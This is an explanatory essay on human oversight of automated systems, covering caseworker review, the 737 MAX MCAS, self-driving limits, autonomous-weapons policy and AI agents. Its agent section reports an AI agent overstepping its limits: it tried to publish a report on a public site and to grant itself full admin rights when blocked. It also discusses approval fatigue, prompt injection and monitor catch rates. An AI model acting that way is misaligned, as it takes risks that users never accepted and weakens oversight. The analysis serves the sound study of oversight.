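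Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 outputs a month from the same system, and 50 of them are wrong. Staff in both offices override 40:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 36 | 4 |
| Right outputs overturned | 4 | 36 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share of the system's errors detected | 72% | 8% |
| Mistakes left | 18 | 82 |

Office B would make only 50 mistakes if its staff accepted everything, fewer than it makes now. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the two offices were equally careful.

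The manager can find the difference by planting errors. She takes 25 old applications whose correct result is certain, attaches a wrong output to each and mixes them into the month's work. Office A should catch about 18 of them and Office B about 2. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which pictures of weapons are inserted into luggage X-rays and the screener is told at once whether they found them. In a benefits office, the planted cases must look like all the others, and the manager must remove them before anyone receives a payment or a refusal.

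Planted errors have weaknesses too. They may be more obvious than the system's real mistakes, so staff may catch them and still miss the real ones. Staff who know about the test may also start overriding anything that looks slightly odd. The manager should therefore also track how many correct outputs staff overturn, and avoid using the results to punish individuals, since that would add another kind of blame.

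Reviewing a sample of real decisions avoids the first weakness. An experienced colleague could decide 200 of the 960 cases in which caseworkers accepted the system's output again, without seeing that output or the caseworker's decision. On average, this would reveal about 3 missed errors at Office A and 10 at Office B. The colleague should also review the 40 overrides, of which 36 would be sound at Office A and only 4 at Office B. Together, the two reviews let the manager estimate the share of errors that each office detects. Chance can noticeably affect the results from one month's small sample, so she should combine several months.

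Planting errors and reviewing a sample of cases work best together. If the system made only one mistake in 1,000 cases, a sample of 200 would usually contain none, and planted errors would be the only practical way to find out whether anyone was paying attention. But nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't imagined, while a reviewer might come across one. Both methods assume there is a right answer. Two experienced reviewers may disagree about a judgment such as whether a family deserves investigation, and the office should measure how often they do before blaming its caseworkers.

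Regulators may accept evidence of human oversight that doesn't show whether staff correct a system's errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether a deployer meets Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether staff have learned about automation bias and had training, and whether a stop button exists. Offices A and B could give identical answers to every question on it. The auditor could instead watch staff at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and correct them properly.

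Measurement needs specialist staff, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat it, though it makes sense to do so for a new version of the system or a new team. Langer and colleagues propose combining measurement with the checklist, for instance by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt, but they present no data on either method. For decisions that can leave someone without money for food, an auditor should probably require at least a small test even when every item on the checklist is met, because the checklist is least informative about whether staff catch errors.

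If staff fail a test, the office still has to find out why. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It treats oversight as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for clues that something is wrong and steps in when there are enough of them. The framework sets out preconditions for noticing a problem and for acting on it, which an office could turn into questions about each error that staff missed:

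- Was the clue available to the caseworker at all?
- If so, did they notice it?
- Did they understand what it meant?
- Did they have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
- Was there a workable way to correct the result in the time they had?

A caseworker who didn't see a payslip because the screen left it out needs the screen changed, but one who saw it and was afraid to act needs a different manager or a clearer rule. The seminar's participants also produced a template for recording who monitors a system and who can step in. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. They have not tested whether organisations that complete the template catch more errors.

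If an office has tried these remedies and its staff still detect only 8% of the system's errors, it should stop counting their review as a safeguard and decide whether it would use the system with nobody checking it.

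## What happens when there are only seconds to act?

A caseworker who misses an error in the morning may still catch it in the afternoon. A pilot or a missile crew may have no second chance. To stop a harmful action, an operator has to finish four steps before it takes effect:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the effect*

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of operators complete all four steps within 10 seconds and a tenth within 6. If the warning time falls from 10 seconds to 6, the share of wrong actions they can stop drops from 50% to 10%. A bigger stop button shortens only the last step. Operators can save time by skipping the second step, understanding, but then they also stop actions that were right.

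Under the break-even rule, overrides reduce errors only if they prevent more than they cause. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and operators also stop 2% of its right actions, they prevent 25 errors and cause 19 with 10 seconds' warning, but with 6 seconds they prevent only 5 and still cause 19. It is then more useful to decide in advance where and when the system may run at all, and a designer, regulator or commander can take weeks to make that decision.

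### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary rule-based software with no machine learning, but its history is the best-documented case of a veto that depended on speed. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. The original version worked like this:

1. It read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.
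2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation could last more than nine seconds.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stopped.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it started again if the reading was still too high.

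A broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not interrupt MCAS. The pilots had to recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", bring the nose back up with the electric trim, flip two cutout switches, and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight.

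The pilots' manuals and training did not describe MCAS before the first crash. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed this among the contributing factors in its 2019 report on Lion Air flight 610. The day before that flight, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually used the cutout switches and landed safely, but their written report did not mention the switches. On 29 October 2018 the next crew faced more than 20 nose-down commands. The captain countered them until he handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short. All 189 people on board died.

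In November 2018 Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that a false reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and reminded them of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had better information when a sensor failed on 10 March 2019. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, they called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the aircraft was fast and badly out of trim, and the first officer could not correct the trim with the manual wheel. The flight recorder showed electric trim working again, followed by another automatic nose-down command, shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

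The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and managing speed and trim better. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence of the design. In its 2019 safety recommendations, the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening.

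According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of its own test pilots took more than ten in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. In November 2020 it required new software, which compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling the column. Pilots also received new checklists and simulator training. The training makes the veto somewhat more reliable, but the software changes matter more because they reduce the need for a fast one. With the sensor comparison, the designers decided in advance that MCAS shouldn't be used when the two readings differ too much.

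### Conditions in which a car may drive itself

Carmakers' operational design domains are limits of this kind. They specify the conditions in which a company has designed an automated system to drive, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Outside those conditions, it is already settled that the system should not drive, but the company can build that limit into the car or print it in the manual and leave the driver to apply it.

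The NTSB examined the second approach after a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The driver of a Tesla Model 3 switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, about ten seconds before a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car was travelling at about 69 miles per hour, or 31 metres per second. It detected no hands on the wheel for most of those ten seconds. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, and the driver died.

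Tesla said in its manual that the steering feature was for limited-access highways, where traffic doesn't cross, but the car allowed it on this road. Tesla told investigators that such limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. The NTSB found that the lorry driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla driver had relied too much on the automation. It also blamed Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended that restriction in 2017, after a similar crash.

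General Motors chose the first approach for Super Cruise, which drivers can switch on only on roads the company has mapped and approved. A camera also checks whether they are watching the road. If a road with crossing lorries isn't on the map, drivers can't switch the system on there, so they don't have to remember what the manual says about such roads.

Enforcing a limit on where a system can operate helps only if the limit excludes the hazard. Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free only on approved roads, yet in February 2024 a Ford using it hit a car that had stopped in a lane of an unlit motorway in San Antonio, killing the other driver. The road was approved, but apparently neither the system nor its driver responded in time to a stationary car in the dark. Restricting the system to mapped roads can keep it away from junctions, but not from a car that broke down two minutes earlier.

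When a system reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it needs a way to hand over control. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 361 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be enough for someone watching a film to look up and take the wheel on a clear road, but it is little time to make sense of an unusual hazard, so the car has to be able to cope if the driver doesn't respond.

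### Stopping safely

The AI Act requires that a stop leave the system in a safe state, which is easiest to explain using a moving car. Engineers call the state a car should reach after a failure a *minimal risk condition*. Stopping in the lane may be safe on a quiet street but deadly on a motorway. Pulling over is usually better if the car has correctly identified what is around it.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. According to a review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, the taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but a person who knew she was under the car would not have done it.

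An aircraft has no safe state until it lands. The cutout switches on the MAX stopped the stabiliser from moving but left it where MCAS had put it, so pilots who used them late stopped the system but were still in danger. A designer who provides a stop control therefore has to work out what happens after each possible stop. If the system could end up with no safe state within reach, that is a reason not to let it start.

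### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Weapons raise the same problem, but with an opponent who is trying to cause errors. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The systems must also pass rigorous tests, and their users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

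The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that can attack without further input but lets the operator override it (DefenseScoop, 2023). In the terms used for welfare offices, a semi-autonomous weapon needs approval and an operator-supervised one allows a veto.

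None of this requires a person to approve each strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate levels" has no formal or agreed definition, which US diplomats said in 2016 was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping this ambiguity. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe what American forces have done so far, but the directive doesn't require it.

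Its more concrete provisions resemble an operational design domain. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials generally must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles and other objects in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption makes sense because a ship's crew cannot safely discuss each missile and the targets are objects in a small area around the ship.

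Limits can also go out of date between the decision and the attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one at a time, or whether the commander's original judgment still covers what the drones find. A tighter time limit would help, but a five-minute limit may make the drones unusable.

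Deployers can also keep more control than the technology requires. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to complete a mission while a supervisor watches. In 2023 its chief executive said an operator still made the final choice to attack or abort. The same drone could therefore be autonomous in one army and semi-autonomous in another.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to the policy.

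The memorandum also requires the military to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. Suppliers can still refuse to sell a system for a given purpose, but they would no longer be able to switch it off after selling it. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of a battle, but it also removes one of the few outside checks on how the military uses such systems.

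Congress may define human judgment more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. If enacted, it would require weapons to have operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the right to intervene would be of little use if the Pentagon buys weapons that act faster than people can respond.

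### Preset standards or a last human check

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-moment override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one approaching. They have to judge the threat from the van's movements, its timing and what is nearby.

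Santoro reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too. If the situation is so new that a model trained on many operations fails, an exhausted person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. In either case, reducing the risk of missing real attackers tends to increase the risk of killing innocent people, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two. He thinks commanders should do this beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement. Otherwise one soldier might fire when 40% sure and another only when 90% sure, and whether the people in the van survived would depend on which soldier they met.

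He would still have people set the limits and then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of attacks that drifts from what the designers expected. He objects to relying on a hurried operator to correct individual decisions with no more information than the system has. The civilian evidence supports him on that narrow point, since people who changed a model's predictions without extra facts made them slightly worse.

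A friendly-fire incident in 2003 shows both the strength of Santoro's argument and its main weakness. An American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and lacked communications that could have given them a wider picture. They accepted the classification and fired. The inquiry also found that the preset criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The late human check failed, as Santoro would predict, but the error it missed came from criteria that people had set in advance with plenty of time.

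Advocates of meaningful human control reply that the people who use a weapon must be able to foresee and limit its effects well enough to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. For example, a commander who approves an acceptable error rate in January cannot know that a school will move into the building next door by March.

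Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add that high average accuracy doesn't reveal which individual outputs are wrong, and that AI can make mistakes a person would easily spot. They also want to apply meaningful human control to decision support, where a person formally approves each target. Their main example is Israel's bombing of Gaza, as described by anonymous sources in investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. One source said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male, although staff knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's military has disputed these accounts and says analysts examine targets independently.

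If the sources are right, the organisation created much of the time pressure. Commanders reportedly judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call such pressure induced scarcity of time, as opposed to the inherent scarcity in nuclear early warning. A preset standard would not have fixed this unless it also set a minimum time for each review, and commanders could have allowed more time without such a standard. Santoro's argument is strong for deadlines set by an incoming missile but much weaker for those set by a manager.

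In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, uses one of his own mistakes to argue for human judgment. In the twentieth hour of a firefight in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but should not have made the decision. He argues that software lacks the understanding of people needed to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

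His story doesn't fit his conclusion well, since an experienced person with good information made the wrong decision. His claim that AI cannot make such judgments is also a prediction about a quickly changing technology. But Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few civilians and little clutter. Limiting the weapons to those conditions gives them an operational design domain, which Santoro could accept too.

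The two camps are closer than they sound. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for limits fixed beforehand on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack, along with supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whatever their error rates. The main disagreement is over who may rely on a general standard. Santoro would let a well-designed system apply one to each target, while the ICRC wants the people planning an attack to judge that particular attack. The ICRC has the better argument when the planners have time to do this, because they may know about the school.

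### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus. In September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a final report on three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint reported in March that the draft text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". This phrase combines the American emphasis on judgment with the campaigners' emphasis on control.

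On 21 November the member states agreed to start drafting an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the rules should be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate for one. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

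Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. States now have to write down what human control requires, which they had avoided for years, but any large military power can still block the resulting text or insist on words as flexible as "appropriate".

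### Nuclear launch

States have gone further to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons than of any other decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, and not AI, should control it. These are political statements without inspections or penalties. The Senate committee's draft would go further by banning, in American law, the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill would.

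A person can keep the launch decision and still depend on a machine for the facts. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI in early warning hope faster detection would give leaders more of that time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because staff would have to check an alarm before anyone acted on it. If AI detected a launch three minutes sooner but staff needed five extra minutes to verify its reasoning, leaders would have two fewer minutes to think.

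Skipping the check would not be sensible, even with a very good system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and that a real attack occurs once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, it would give 101 alarms, and 100 of them would be false.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system gave a false alarm of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He had only minutes, but he could compare the satellite warning with the radar. A system that combined the satellite and radar data into a single probability might have been more accurate, but an officer who saw only that number would have had nothing to check it against.

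## What changes when the system is a general-purpose agent?

A bail recommendation or a fraud flag gives a person one output to accept or reject. An AI agent works towards a goal through many actions, such as reading files, running programs, sending messages and spending money, and it chooses each action based on what happened before. The finished work may look fine even though one of the steps did damage, for example by sending private data to a stranger. A welfare office can divide the roles of setting a task and overseeing it among several employees, but an agent's user often does both alone, and mainly wants the job done.

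### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a finance clerk asks an agent to handle the month's invoices. She has four ways to control it, though they don't work equally well at every step:

| Step | Withhold access | Require approval | Stop the work | Reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Open one mailbox to it | Seldom worthwhile | At any time | Nothing to undo |
| Match invoices to orders | Let it read orders but not create them | When the figures disagree | At any time | Correct the match |
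| Change a supplier's bank details | Leave this to staff | After phoning the supplier | Before the next payment | Restore the old details, if no money has gone out |
| Queue payments | Cap the daily total | Sign off the day's list | Before release | Cancel the payment |
| Release payments | Keep the bank login from it | Above a set amount | Only before release | Ask for the money back |
| Write to suppliers | Let it only draft | Before sending | Only before sending | Send a correction |

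An agent's riskiest step may look harmless. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails new bank details. The agent updates the record, which is easy to reverse, and later pays the right amount to a familiar name. Each action looks acceptable by itself, so a clerk who approves them one at a time could easily approve both and send the money to the fraudster.

As a safeguard, accountants don't let the person who edits supplier records also release payments. If the clerk gives the agent a manager's login with both permissions, the company loses that safeguard without anyone having decided to give it up. Stopping the agent may also cause problems. If the clerk stops it after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay the invoice again.

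### When approval becomes routine

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an agent ask permission before every action tends to weaken the oversight it is meant to provide. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can properly read them. The user has to judge each request and keep the whole plan in mind while doing their own work, so they start approving out of habit. Over time they also do less of the underlying task themselves and lose the skill they need to spot a bad step.

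Training could make this worse. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and improve agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

This position paper has no experiment of its own, and the evidence it collects is strongest on attention. For example, it cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence of lasting harm to people's skills is weaker. It includes brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is quite different from supervising an agent, and colonoscopy studies of doctors' skills that have conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues present the training problem as a possibility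 and don't show that it has happened.

Developers can use their records to test the claim about attention. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research firm, to do coding work. In each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused only 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

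The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers and may have been less careful. The fall over a session supports the claim that frequent requests wear down attention. It isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill, since it happened within a single session.

Anthropic also tested a classifier that automatically reviews each proposed action. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

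The evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in agents that can run longer without interruption.

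Many users had stopped approving individual actions anyway. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

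Experienced users give agents more freedom but still intervene. In an earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong.

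There are other explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. A turn without approvals probably also contains more work, which gives users more chances to interrupt. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Users and administrators can choose a different setting, but many will presumably keep the default. For those who do, the developer has decided how much their agent may do without asking.

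### Where to put the human decisions

The company with the invoice agent could require human approval based on the type of action, whether it can be reversed, or how much money is at stake. It could also limit what the agent can access. Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a month and takes ten actions on each. Thirty of the invoices are for more than £10,000, and 12 suppliers ask to change their bank details.

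| Rule | Decisions for staff each month | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 4,000 | A tired clerk approves a bad one |
| Approve actions that can't be undone | At least 400, one for each payment | A reversible change misdirects a later payment |
| Approve payments above £10,000 | 30 | The agent makes many smaller wrong payments |
| Block changes to bank details and cap daily payments | 12, plus any payments above the cap | The agent makes wrong payments within the cap |

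Under the first rule, the clerk gets about 190 requests each working day. If she does as well as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the bad actions among her first 50 requests and 5% after that, she would catch about 8% overall. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right would make four mistakes a month, and she would catch about one every three months.

Fewer requests would help, but the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The clerk also needs a way to check whether a request is sound. When a supplier appears to have changed its bank, she can phone the number already on file and ask. Twelve calls a month are manageable, and they give her information the agent doesn't have.

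Sorting actions by reversibility avoids interrupting people over harmless steps. Anthropic's automated check partly does this, as it aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. But a reversible step can set up an irreversible one, as the change of bank details does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. A daily payment list that marked every recently changed bank account would make it much easier to connect the change to the payment. Users' greater willingness to reject plans also suggests that they pay more attention to larger pieces of work, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

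A threshold based on the amount is easy to explain and audit, but a fraudster can stay below it. Ten invoices for £9,900 add up to £99,000, so the company should also limit the total it pays each supplier over a week or month. Some harm is also hard to measure in money, such as the harm from sending a confidential contract to the wrong firm.

Limiting access is the only one of these rules that works when nobody is paying attention. If the agent can pay only accounts already on file, and no more than £50,000 a day, the company knows the most it can lose before someone reviews the day's payments. The limit matters because invoices come from outsiders, who could hide instructions to the agent in them, an attack called prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models with the automated check on. The latest models also resisted nearly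 all attempts without the check, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. But the attacks had been designed against an older model, and a fraudster would adapt them to the one the company uses.

Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If a company makes its limits too tight, staff may also get around them by giving the agent a login with more access.

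For the invoices, it is probably best to set access limits first and have staff handle the few cases that cross them. The clerk can review each day's payments as a batch, and an automated check can cover the remaining actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Its results suggest that this will help only if there are few such changes and the reviewer has time to understand each one.

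### When the agent reaches a limit

A blocked agent may look for another way to finish the job. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do. In another case, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Both actions would have completed the task, but with a risk the user had not accepted.

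Microsoft has drafted rules against this kind of behaviour for the models it builds itself. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, places human control above finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand and must count any breach of the code as a failure. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that they may not hide their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

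For example, the invoice agent might receive a bill with no matching order. An agent trying only to clear the queue could create a matching order. Under Microsoft's draft, it should leave the bill unpaid and explain why. The company using the agent would have to accept that result, because judging the agent only by the share of invoices it cleared would reward the behaviour the draft forbids.

When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. The company invited public comments and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but not of how they actually behave.

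Once a company has trained a model on such rules, deployers can test whether it follows them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't. Deployers could also stop an agent halfway through harmless tasks and check that none of its processes are still running. They should keep limits on the agent's access even if it passes, since taking away a bank login works whether or not the agent cooperates.

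### When the developer withholds a model

Deployers and users can choose only among the models that developers offer. A developer can keep a model from the public, limit who may use it or block some uses, and Anthropic did all three in 2026.

In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software.

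By restricting access, Anthropic also chose who could use the model to defend themselves. A small hospital outside the programme could not use it to test its own systems, even if they were as vulnerable as a large bank's.

In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which let most people use the stronger one for most purposes. But such a filter can also catch legitimate requests. A security tester checking a client's network may ask much the same question as a criminal, and neither can overrule the developer's filter.

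In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic can still use new models itself, but it will wait 14 days before using each one for research on making AI more capable. A model can therefore affect the world before the public has access to it.

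Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

### Should companies make that choice?

One argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they are the first to learn what a model can do and can hold it back the same day. Governments are much slower, as Amodei complains in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The EU has postponed the human oversight duties in its AI Act until at least December 2027, by which time developers will probably have replaced the models they offer now.

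Amodei also argues that one company's caution can spread to others. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice afterward. This is plausible, since the companies compete for the same researchers. But he is describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't say how many of the practices rivals have adopted.

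The main argument against relying on companies is that one company's refusal does not bind the others. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic withholds a model and a rival releases a similar one three months later, the public gains three months to prepare, but Anthropic loses customers and may be less willing to wait next time.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as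 possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, a few months of extra care from the leading companies could matter a great deal, but if Lifland is right, those months will help only if they lead to something longer.

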